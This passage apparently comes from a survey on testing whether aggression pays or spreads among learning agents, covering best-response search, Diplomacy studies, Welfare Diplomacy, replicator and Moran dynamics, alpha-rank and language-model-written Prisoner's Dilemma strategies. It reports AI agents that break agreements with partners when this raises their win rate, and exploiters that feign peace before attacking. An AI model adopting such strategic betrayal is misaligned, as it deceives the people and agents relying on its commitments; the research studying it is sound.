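The planted policy should be about as hard to learn as the policies the search might be missing, because a search that learns to stop shooting at a wall may still fail to learn to dodge. Researchers can also start a training run from Guard. If the agent keeps playing Guard, the algorithm can hold on to a better policy, so the difficulty is probably in finding one. If the agent drifts back to a policy that earns less, the learning is unreliable.

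Repeating the search with different random seeds makes it less likely to miss a better policy. If each run has a 30% chance of finding that policy, the chance that every run misses it is 17% with five runs and 3% with ten. The share of runs that find the planted policy gives a rough estimate of the chance of success per run.

Researchers should also vary the algorithm and the amount of training. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained best responses with three methods and kept the highest result. The last 50 training iterations changed each result by less than 1%, and the other two methods reached at least 94% of the value found by the first. This makes it less likely that the search missed a better policy because one algorithm was badly tuned. All three could still miss the same policy, for example if it depends on a long sequence of moves that none of them tries.

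The starting policy also matters, because an agent that starts as a copy of the aggressive policy can already aim, while one that starts from a peaceful policy may be better at collecting apples. If both end up with the same reward and rate of fire, the result probably does not depend on the starting policy. If the aggressive start ends at 25 apples and the peaceful start at 28, the aggressive policy has a regret of at least 3, and training from the aggressive start failed to find the better policy.

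Martin and Sandholm train several candidate responses at once. They found that if only the best candidate learns, the others may never improve enough to be chosen, so their method trains every candidate and gives more weight to those that currently earn more. This would suit the comparison here because a peaceful candidate that starts slightly behind an aggressive one could still catch up.

Choosing the best of several candidates introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose ten policies have the same true payoff, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 apple. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 apples too high on average. Researchers should therefore choose the best policy with one set of episodes and measure its payoff with another, so that noise doesn't make an ordinary policy look like a profitable deviation.

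An easier first step is to try a few hand-written deviations, such as never firing or firing only in retaliation. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends this kind of restricted search when the exact calculation is impossible.

### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to control a majority of its supply centres. Players negotiate before each turn, then all move at once, and their agreements are not binding. Because only one player can win outright, attacks are unavoidable. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, asked when a player gains by attacking someone after agreeing not to.

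The Diplomacy experiments started with agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Their networks were frozen, and a procedure was added for making agreements about the next turn. Under a peace agreement, neither player may move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns. In another version, two players agree on every move each will make. Agents that could negotiate and always kept their agreements won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate.

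Agents that broke agreements did better still. A "Conditional Deviator" makes the same agreements as an honest agent, then simulates the next turn assuming its partner will keep its word. It breaks the agreement if doing so has a higher estimated value than any action that keeps it. These agents won two to three times as often as honest ones. A lone deviator that wins twice as often as each of six honest players has a 25% win rate if exactly one player wins each game, compared with 14.3% for an honest player in its place. Always keeping agreements was therefore not a best response to players who never punished betrayal.

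Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond to betrayal. Some stopped negotiating with anyone who had betrayed them, which reduced the deviators' advantage and in some cases reversed it. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, spent the rest of the game choosing moves to maximise their own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

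The researchers next searched for a better way to betray Sanctioning Agents. Their "Learned Deviator" keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a first threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below a second. They tried many pairs of thresholds and, for each pair, ran over 40,000 games in which one deviator faced six Sanctioning Agents.

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on every move |
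|---|---|---|
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 | 110 |

The best deviator waited until late in the game, when less time remained for punishment. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. This win rate does not measure the benefit of betrayal, because the deviator's thresholds lead it to break agreements when its position is favourable.

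In absolute terms, winning 1.7% more often than each of six opponents raises a player's win rate only from 14.3% to about 14.5%. Over 40,000 games, the standard error of such a win rate is almost 0.2 percentage points, about as large as the gain, and picking the best of many threshold pairs tends to exaggerate the gain. But the search adjusted only two numbers, so an agent that could learn a whole new policy might find a form of betrayal that wins much more often.

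The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements, but it may still have attacked often, because attacking a player with whom it had no agreement did not count as a betrayal. The experiment shows that sanctions can make one kind of aggression unprofitable while agents continue to fight in other ways.

The sanctions are themselves a form of aggression, and a Sanctioning Agent may give up some of its own chance of winning to hurt the deviator. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. Its members can gain a little by betraying others, and they may also gain by no longer punishing betrayal. If they learned to stop punishing it, betrayal could become profitable again.

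Results from ordinary play are weaker evidence about whether betrayal helps an agent win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines 24 games between humans and Cicero, a Diplomacy program that negotiates in English. Cicero won 20 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 by chance. Software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to other humans, though only about half of the detected cases were real. Cicero could therefore win while apparently breaking few commitments. To learn whether breaking more would have helped, researchers would have to change how often Cicero does so and play it against the same opponents.

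### Exploiting peaceful language models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) changed the rules of Diplomacy so that lasting peace could benefit everyone. Each year, a player receives one point for every supply centre it owns beyond its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points. Disbanding an army therefore earns points but leaves territory undefended.

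They had language models play all seven countries for ten years. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, mainly because its players took unclaimed territory and then disarmed. To test whether an aggressive player could do better against them, the researchers built an exploiter that changes its behaviour twice:

- It begins by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agents.
- Once the others have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that reinforcement learning had trained for conquest in ordinary Diplomacy.
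- When it owns more than ten supply centres, or two years remain, it goes back to the GPT-4 policy, disarms and collects points.

A single exploiter profited from the other six players. Mukobi and colleagues call the gain exploitability, but they calculate it by comparing the exploiter's points with what the same country earned when everyone was peaceful, so it measures the peaceful policy's regret. The models often left territory undefended and kept disarming beside hostile neighbours, and they still described an attacker's motives as peaceful long after the attacks began.

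The size of the gain is uncertain. With one exploiter, the researchers played a single game for each of five countries and reported the largest gain. The best of five games could show a gain by chance alone, although the pattern of undefended territory supports the conclusion that attacking was beneficial. The limited search may also have missed a larger gain. Language models prompted to exploit the others did much worse than the conquest policy, so a study that tried only prompting would have underestimated the benefit of aggression.

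With two exploiters, the measured gain fell. Together they conquered more of the map, but they had to share it, and the measure counts only the gain of the less successful partner. Welfare also fell when all seven GPT-4 players used the exploiter policy. Attacking was beneficial against peaceful players, but the experiment did not test whether it was a best response to other exploiters.

Peace could still be an equilibrium of a game with these rules if the players punished attacks. Mukobi and colleagues proved this for a simplified map with at least six players. In their equilibria, everyone disarms in an agreed year, and if one player breaks the agreement, the others rearm and take its territory. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points. But in a ten-year game, an agreement to disarm at the end of year eight would fail, because an attacker could seize territory before the others had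 time to respond.

*Welfare Diplomacy* tested models from 2023 that had no training in the game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. Ordinary training made them opportunistic, and they learned to exploit even advanced models. The study then used Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how the other agent is learning. In three two-player games, the resulting policies earned higher combined payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. Greedy agents are only some of the possible opponents, so training a new best response against the frozen policies could still reveal a profitable attack.

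## Whether aggression spreads in a simulated population

A search for a profitable deviation changes only one agent's policy. But if attacking raises that agent's payoff, other agents may start attacking too, and an attack that yields 4 in a peaceful population may yield much less once half the population attacks. Evolutionary game theory models how policies spread when agents more often copy those with higher payoffs. Researchers can use it to calculate from an existing payoff table, without further training, whether aggression would take over, persist alongside other policies or die out.

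### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of a very large population that uses policy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that policy against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A policy spreads while it earns more than the average and declines while it earns less. With only two policies, and x as the share of attackers, this becomes

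dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S)]

The expression in square brackets is the advantage of attacking over peace calculated earlier, with x in place of q. The three standard games give these results:

| Game | dx/dt | What happens to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | x(1 − x) | Takes over from any starting share above zero |
| Chicken | x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) | Settles at half the population |
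| Stag Hunt | x(1 − x)(2x − 1) | Takes over from above half, dies out from below half |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attackers grow from 1% of the population to 50% in 4.6 units of time, and to 99% in 9.2. By then the average payoff has fallen from 2.98 to 1.02, because each agent gains 1 by attacking but loses 3 whenever its partner attacks. In Chicken, attackers stop spreading when they reach half the population, which is the game's mixed equilibrium.

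The same equation can describe a single learner, with x as the probability that it attacks. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) explains that the equation is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm that shifts probability toward actions with higher payoffs. Agents that learn by training neural networks follow the equation only loosely.

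The result for Chicken depends on all the agents belonging to one population. Suppose instead that the payoffs stay the same, but residents always meet intruders and each group copies only its own members. The share of attackers among residents, x, then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 2y), and the share among intruders, y, changes at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − 2x). If 51% of residents and 49% of intruders attack at first, the difference widens until every resident attacks and every intruder is peaceful.

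A third policy can make aggression temporary. In the earlier example with Guard, which is peaceful toward peaceful agents and evades attackers, suppose the population starts with 90% Peace, 5% Attack and 5% Guard. Attack earns 3.7, more than either alternative, so it spreads. While attackers remain, Guard earns more than Peace, so its share grows relative to that of Peace. Eventually Attack has too few peaceful victims, earns less than Guard and dies out, leaving a mixture of Guard and Peace.

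### Small populations and chance

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, where a policy that earns less than the average always declines. In a population of ten, such a policy can take over if it happens to be copied a few times. The Moran process models this role of chance in a finite population. At each step, it picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to that agent's payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Eventually every agent has the same policy. A policy's fixation probability is the probability that it replaces all the others after starting with a single agent.

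If the newcomer's policy always earns r times as much as the existing one, its fixation probability in a population of N is

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When both policies earn the same, the probability of takeover is 1/N. A policy that earns 10% less than the existing one has a 5.9% chance of taking over a population of ten, but only about 3 chances in a million in a population of 100. A policy that earns 10% more can also die out by chance, and does so 85% of the time in the population of ten, usually while it still has only a few copies.

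In a Stag Hunt, what each policy earns changes as the mixture changes. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the payoffs of attackers and peaceful agents when there are i attackers, the fixation probability of one attacker is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and i from 1 to k. A lone attacker among nine peaceful agents earns 3, while each of the others earns about 3.6. It nevertheless has an 11.5% chance of taking over, slightly better than the 10% it would have if the policies always earned the same. It needs only a short run of luck, because attackers earn more than peaceful agents as soon as there are four of them. In a population of 100 the chance is less than 1 in 50,000, much closer to the replicator equation's answer of zero.

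The Moran process is also affected by adding a constant to every payoff. A lone peaceful agent among nine attackers earns 0 in this Stag Hunt, so the process never copies it. If every payoff were 10 points higher, the agent would have some chance of being copied, although no agent's incentives would have changed. Adding a constant does not affect the replicator equation, or a process in which agents respond to the difference between two payoffs.

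### How α-rank works

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use such a process to rank the policies in an empirical game. The method works on profiles, meaning combinations of one policy per player:

1. Give each player its own population of m agents, all with the same policy.
2. Introduce a mutant, an agent with a different policy, into one of the populations. Mutants are so rare that each one takes over its population or dies out before the next appears.
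3. Calculate the mutant's fixation probability from the payoff table.
4. Build a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a profile, and the chain moves to a new profile when a mutant takes over.
5. Calculate the share of time the chain spends in each profile in the long run, called its stationary distribution, and rank the profiles by that share.

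Inside a population, an agent compares its payoff with that of another member and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other one earns. The parameter α sets the strength of selection. At α = 0 payoffs are irrelevant and copying is a coin toss, while at high α agents almost always copy the better-paid policy. Because opponents come from other populations, which are not changing at that moment, Δ stays the same throughout the takeover. The fixation probability is therefore

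ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. This is the Moran formula with e^(αΔ) in place of r. For m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant that earns 1 more than the others takes over 9.6% of the time, one that earns the same does so 2% of the time, and one that earns 1 less does so 0.07% of the time.

All possible mutants are equally likely. With two players and two policies each, two mutants are possible at any time, so the chance of moving to a particular neighbouring profile is half that mutant's fixation probability.

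The policies in the simulated population can be trained networks. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, trained deep Q-networks with several styles of play to solve a graph-colouring problem together. They then simulated the combinations of styles and ranked them with α-rank. The same design would work with an aggressive and a peaceful style.

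### Results for the three games

Applying the formula to the three games, with 50 agents in each population, gives these shares of time:

| Game | Selection | Both peaceful | Only player 1 attacks | Only player 2 attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | α = 0.01 | 14% | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | very strong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Chicken | α = 0.01 | 19% | 31% | 31% | 19% |
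| Chicken | very strong | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | α = 0.01 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 31% |
| Stag Hunt | very strong | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When selection is weak, the population spends a substantial share of its time at every profile, including mutual peace in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where either player would gain by attacking. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore recommend raising the selection strength α until the ranking stops changing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population already spends 98.5% of its time at mutual attack when α = 0.1.

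A response graph shows the results for strong selection. It has a point for each profile, and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player can make that change by switching policy without losing payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every arrow points toward more attacking, so none leaves mutual attack. In Chicken, arrows lead from mutual peace and from mutual attack to the two profiles where only one player attacks. In Stag Hunt, arrows lead from those two profiles to mutual peace or mutual attack. A sink component is a group of profiles that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. Under strong selection, the chain spends almost all its time in sink components. If a sink component has only one profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium.

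In *α-Rank-Collections*, Pieroth and Bichler (2022) found the same pattern in the Hawk-Dove game, in which two players fight over a resource or back down. When the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, all the weight fell on mutual fighting. When they resembled Chicken, the weight was split equally between the two profiles in which only one player fights. When one player had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and the other had Chicken payoffs, all the weight fell on the profile in which only the player with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs fights.

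The even split in Stag Hunt depends on the particular payoffs. It arises because a player loses the same amount, 1, by being the only one to leave either mutual peace or mutual attack. If the payoff for mutual attack were 2 instead of 1, a player would lose 2 by being the only one to leave it. Mutants would then have more trouble breaking up mutual attack, and it would have 99% of the weight at α = 0.1. Mutual peace would still be an equilibrium with twice the payoff for each agent, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily conclude that it was unstable.

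Another version of α-rank would still split the weight equally between the two equilibria. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) describe this version in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. It makes α infinite, so the size of a gain or loss no longer matters, and adds a small perturbation that lets the chain move against the arrows. A study should state which version it used and list all the sink components, since two equilibria can both be stable even when one has nearly all the weight.

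Even with a share of 50%, a population may rarely change from peace to attack. In the original Stag Hunt, with α = 0.1, it takes about 1,400 mutants on average before one breaks up mutual peace, and half the time the population then returns to peace. With α = 1, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ mutants, so any simulation of reasonable length would stay in the equilibrium it reached first.

### Cycles, drift and best responses

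Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-rank for games where policies beat one another in a cycle. In the Nash equilibrium of a biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, players choose the three moves with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. Under strong selection, α-rank gives each move one third, because each is equally easy for a mutant to displace. These shares describe how long each policy lasts, not how often to play it. A player who used them as move probabilities could be exploited by an opponent who knew the payoffs.

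The Guard example contains a cycle of this kind, even though none of its equilibria includes Attack. Peace and Guard earn the same against Guard, so a Peace mutant sometimes takes over a Guard population by chance. The other population then gains by switching from Guard to Attack. The first population responds by returning to Guard, after which the second gains by dropping Attack. With 50 agents per population and very strong selection, α-rank gives mutual Guard 85% of the weight and profiles containing Attack 8%. With 1,000 agents, chance takeovers are rarer, and the weight on profiles containing Attack falls to 0.5%.

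That 8% shows that a population without attackers can lose its defences and become worth attacking, but not that attacking is a best response to Guard. The profile in which one player attacks and the other plays Guard has about 3% of the weight, split between its two versions. The attacker in it earns 1 when it could earn 3, a regret of 2. To learn whether aggression is a best response, a researcher has to calculate each profile's regret as well as its rank.

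Like any result from a payoff table, the ranking covers only the policies in the table. If Guard were left out of this game, α-rank would give all the weight to mutual attack.

α-rank has two practical advantages over searching for Nash equilibria. For any finite α it produces a single ranking, so the analyst does not have to choose between equilibria, although the choice of α and of the method's version can change the result in a similar way. It also works with more than two players and with payoffs that are not zero-sum. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to poker with three and four players, and to ten agents playing simulated soccer. The soccer analysis showed many cycles, and only six of the ten agents received any weight.

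For symmetric two-player games, they also give a shortcut that uses a single population and compares what the mutant earns against an existing agent with what that agent earns against the mutant. They used it in Go, chess and soccer, where this comparison identifies the winner. It would be badly misleading in a test of aggression because it ignores what each policy earns against copies of itself. An attacker earns more than its peaceful victim in all three standard games, so the shortcut would give attack all the weight even in Stag Hunt, where two peaceful agents earn the most. The version with one population per player avoids this problem.

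Computation limits the number of players. The time to find the stationary distribution grows with the cube of the number of profiles. For five players, Pieroth and Bichler report 0.03 seconds with two policies each and 397 seconds with six (7,776 profiles). In the shared orchard, adding a third policy would raise the number of profiles from 4,096 to 531,441. *α^α-Rank* (2019) replaces the exact calculation with stochastic optimisation, an approximate method that does not need the complete payoff table at the start.

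The link between α-rank and the replicator equation is also weaker than researchers had hoped. An attractor is a set of population states that draws in all nearby states and contains no smaller set that does so. Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink component. Later researchers conjectured that each contains exactly one, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this by constructing games in which two sink components lie in the same attractor. In such a game, α-rank would give two separate outcomes where the replicator equation has only one.

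The counterexamples do not affect the three standard games. All three are potential games, in which a single function of the profile rises whenever a player switches to a policy with a higher payoff. Sink components match attractors in potential games and in zero-sum games, but an empirical game with many trained policies may be neither.

### Noisy and uncertain payoffs

Under very strong selection, only the direction of each arrow matters, so a tiny payoff difference can change the whole ranking. For example, if the payoff of mutual attack in Chicken rises from 0 to 0.95, it is still just below the 1 that a peaceful agent earns against an attacker, and strong selection still gives half the weight to each one-sided attack. But if simulation error puts that payoff at 1.02, the table becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and all the weight moves to mutual attack. The two cases are almost the same when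 measured by regret, because the true regret of mutual attack is only 0.05.

Rowland and colleagues calculated how many episodes would prevent such mistakes. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, the smallest difference that decides an arrow is d, and there are K players and |S| profiles. To get every arrow right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate each profile more than

8M² ln(2K|S|/δ) / d²

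times. For the three standard games, subtracting 2 from every payoff gives M = 2, and d is 1. At 95% confidence, this comes to 185 episodes per profile. If the smallest difference were 0.1, it would be about 18,500.

A researcher rarely knows the smallest difference in advance, so Rowland and colleagues propose a method that keeps a list of undecided arrows, simulates only the profiles they connect, and removes an arrow once the confidence intervals for its two payoffs no longer overlap. The method cannot finish if two payoffs are exactly equal, as the payoffs to Peace and Guard are against Guard. The researcher then has to set a limit and treat the pairs that are still undecided as ties.

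Rowland and colleagues ran experiments on payoff tables from simulated soccer and three-player poker. With α finite, reasonably accurate rankings took on the order of 1,000 episodes per profile, and stronger selection required more. In soccer, ten agents produced 900 comparisons, and the strictest stopping rules exhausted a budget of 100,000 episodes without settling all of them. Rowland and colleagues also showed how to turn the remaining uncertainty about payoffs into upper and lower bounds on each profile's weight. For a study of aggression, this range would be more useful than the ranking alone, because it would show when the simulations have not settled whether aggression spreads, as when mutual attack could have anywhere between 0 and 100% of the weight.

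More simulation does not reduce uncertainty about what the players want. Pieroth and Bichler deal with this uncertainty by running α-rank on each plausible set of payoffs and averaging the results, weighted by each set's probability. In their Hawk-Dove example, each player independently has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma with probability p and those of a Chicken-like game otherwise. Mutual fighting then has weight p², and each one-sided attack has weight (1 − p²)/2. At p = 0.75, mutual fighting has 56% of the weight, compared with 100% if both players are assumed to have the more likely payoffs.

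They also found a sharp threshold in a model of school admissions. Four equilibrium profiles had about 97% of the weight when students valued their first-choice school at 100 and their second choice at 70, but no weight when the second choice's value rose above 75.

### Duplicated policies

Adding a second copy of a policy to a payoff table gives players no new option and changes nobody's regret, but it can change the α-rank results. Suppose a Stag Hunt table lists Peace once and Attack twice, perhaps because two training runs produced networks that behave identically. Both players are then peaceful in one profile and both attack in four. Under strong selection, α-rank gives each of these five profiles the same weight, so the share of mutual attack rises from 50% to 80%. With ten copies of Attack, its share would be 99%.

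Researchers often repeat training with different random seeds, so tables of trained policies are likely to contain near-duplicates. If most of the runs happened to produce attackers, α-rank could make aggression look dominant for that reason alone. Researchers can guard against this by grouping policies that behave alike before ranking them, or by repeating the ranking with some of the near-duplicates removed.

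A rating method is clone-invariant if adding duplicate agents does not change its ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that Nash averaging has this property, but it is defined only for two-player zero-sum games. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several rating methods when one of eight agents had a near-copy, and found that ranking errors generally increased.

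*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players act as if a mediator drew a profile at random and told each player its part. No player can gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one policy instead. The method picks an equilibrium in which players lose as much as possible by ignoring the mediator. A policy's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who commits to it, so it is never above zero.

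In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator always tells both players to attack, so Attack is rated 0 and Peace −1. In Stag Hunt, it tells both to be peaceful half the time and both to attack half the time, and each policy is rated −0.5. In Chicken, the mediator chooses which player attacks, and each policy is again rated −0.5. Adding ten copies of Attack would not change any of these ratings.

Although the rating is clone-invariant, it leaves out information needed to assess aggression. The tie in Stag Hunt doesn't show that mutual peace has four times the payoff of mutual attack, and the tie in Chicken doesn't show that attacking is the better choice only if the other player is peaceful. The rating also doesn't describe how a population would move from one profile to another, as the α-rank chain does. Researchers still use α-rank for this kind of comparison. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026),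 in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used it with a voting-based rating to compare game-playing programs across more than 400 environments.

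## Aggressive and cooperative strategies written by language models

Evolutionary analysis starts from a set of policies, which language models can write. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then tested which kind would spread. The models wrote aggressive strategies because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned aggression from rewards. The experiment can therefore show whether this aggression was a good policy, but not why a trained agent becomes aggressive.

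### Strategies on request

The game was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting, which represents attacking, always earns more in a single round, but an opponent can retaliate in later rounds, so cooperating may earn more overall.

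ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies per attitude in plain language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python programs. Willis and colleagues repeated this for each of three prompt styles. The default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The second style also had the model criticise and rewrite its answer. The third described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

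The programs mostly behaved as labeled. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated with each other in almost every round, while its aggressive programs cooperated with the cooperative ones in only 26% of rounds. Cooperative and neutral programs were hard to tell apart, since both usually opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Aggressive programs usually opened by defecting.

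### When the aggressive strategies earned more

With ChatGPT-4o's default prompt, aggressive strategies earned an average of 1.81 per round against aggressive opponents and 2.09 against cooperative ones. Cooperative strategies earned 1.55 and 3.00. If p is the share of opponents that are aggressive, aggression earns more when

1.81p + 2.09(1 − p) > 1.55p + 3.00(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 0.91/1.17, or about 78%. Of these two attitudes, aggression is therefore the better response only when more than 78% of opponents are aggressive. Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the table of whole strategies is a Stag Hunt.

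An aggressive strategy beat its cooperative opponent by 2.09 to 1.55, but a cooperative strategy would have scored 3.00 against the same opponent. Outscoring an opponent is therefore poor evidence that aggression is a best response.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro). The same calculation gives different answers for different models and prompts:

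| Model and prompt | Aggressive vs aggressive | Cooperative vs aggressive | Aggressive vs cooperative | Cooperative vs cooperative | Aggression earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 | over 78% of opponents are aggressive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 | over 91% are aggressive |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 1.000 | 1.890 | 1.893 | 2.982 | never |
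| Gemini 2.5 Flash, negotiation | 1.290 | 0.985 | 1.796 | 2.574 | over 72% are aggressive |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-critique | 2.159 | 2.259 | 2.405 | 2.685 | never |

The two studies cover 18 combinations of model and prompt. In all 18, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones against cooperative opponents. In 13, they also earned more against aggressive opponents, so cooperation was the better attitude against either kind of opponent. In the other five, aggressive strategies earned more against aggressive opponents.

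Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies earned 1.890 against aggressive ones, while two aggressive strategies playing each other earned 1.000 each. The published payoffs and cooperation rates imply that when a cooperative strategy met an aggressive one, exactly one player cooperated in about 59% of rounds, neither did in about 41%, and both almost never did. This pattern would arise if many of the aggressive programs opened with a defection and then copied their opponent. Such a program and tit-for-tat take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so both average 2.5, whereas two such programs always defect against each other and earn 1 each.

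Opening with a defection was also a handicap in a tournament from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), in which language models competed against well-known fixed strategies. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move, died out by the fourth of five phases. Grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then never cooperates again, grew from two players to five.

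These comparisons treat each attitude as a single policy, although a player drew one of 25 programs at random before every match. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure the typical effect of a prompt. As in the Gathering tables, the average can hide an unusually good aggressive program. Full cooperation is also not an exact best response, because against an opponent that cooperates unless attacked, a program that cooperated for 999 rounds and defected in the last would average 3.002 per round instead of 3.

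### How often aggression took over

Both studies then ran a Moran process, which copies agents with higher payoffs more often, in a population of 12. Some runs began with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. A run ended when only one attitude was left. If all attitudes had the same payoffs, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs from the balanced start and 67% from the aggressive majority.

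With ChatGPT-4o's default prompt, aggression took over in 14% of runs from the balanced start and 66% from the aggressive majority. The second figure is close to chance because the two strategies earn almost the same when there are eight aggressive agents and four cooperative ones. An aggressive agent then averages 1.91 and a cooperative agent 1.95. Aggressive agents start to earn more than cooperative ones once there are nine of them.

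In the 2026 experiment, when the population started balanced and the game had no noise, cooperative was the most common final attitude in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral was most common in the other two, in one case by 4 of 500 runs. Neutral and cooperative strategies behaved very similarly, so the more important result is that aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

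With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default prompt and no noise, aggression took over in 12% of runs that started with an aggressive majority, although it was never the better response. The Moran formula gives 13% when applied to the published payoffs with only aggressive and cooperative agents, so chance in such a small population is enough to explain the takeovers.

Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times, but always with the same library of 25 strategies per attitude. More runs reduce the uncertainty about what those strategies would do, but not about what the model would write if asked again. Regenerating strategies can change the results. In the first version of the paper, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's libraries were incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar regenerated them, the number of combinations in which cooperation came first rose from nine to ten.

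The comparison between companies has a similar weakness. Each model converted its own strategies into code, so a difference between models could come from their strategies or their programming. Gemini 2.5 Flash often produced the most aggressive outcomes, but this does not show that Google's training made it more aggressive, especially since the two Gemini models differed substantially from each other.

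### Self-critique made aggression less costly

Zúñiga Bolívar divided the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, giving all three kinds of opponent equal weight. This ratio rose for all four models when they criticised and rewrote their strategies, including from 0.605 to 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.454 to 0.577 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

With self-critique, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 59% of runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12% without it. They still earned less than its cooperative strategies against both aggressive and cooperative opponents, but self-critique had narrowed the gap, so they could more easily take over by chance.

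Some of the improvement came from behaving less aggressively. The gap in cooperation rates between Claude's cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 percentage points to 16. Willis and colleagues had also found that self-critique helped ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies by making them cooperate more. The prompt still used the word "aggressive" although the behaviour had changed, so showing that self-critique makes aggression more effective requires measuring aggression as well as payoff.

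The ratio is also a poor guide to best responses. With self-critique, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest ratio, 0.925, but its aggressive strategies did worse than its cooperative ones against both aggressive and cooperative opponents. With the negotiation prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ratio, 0.822, but its aggressive strategies earned more than its cooperative ones when over 72% of opponents were aggressive.

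### What noise changed

In the noisy games, every move had a 10% chance of switching to the opposite one. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would give 67%. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations of model and prompt above that level in the text, but the paper's results table shows three, at 70%, 73% and 77%. All three used Gemini models, and the 70% is within sampling error of chance.

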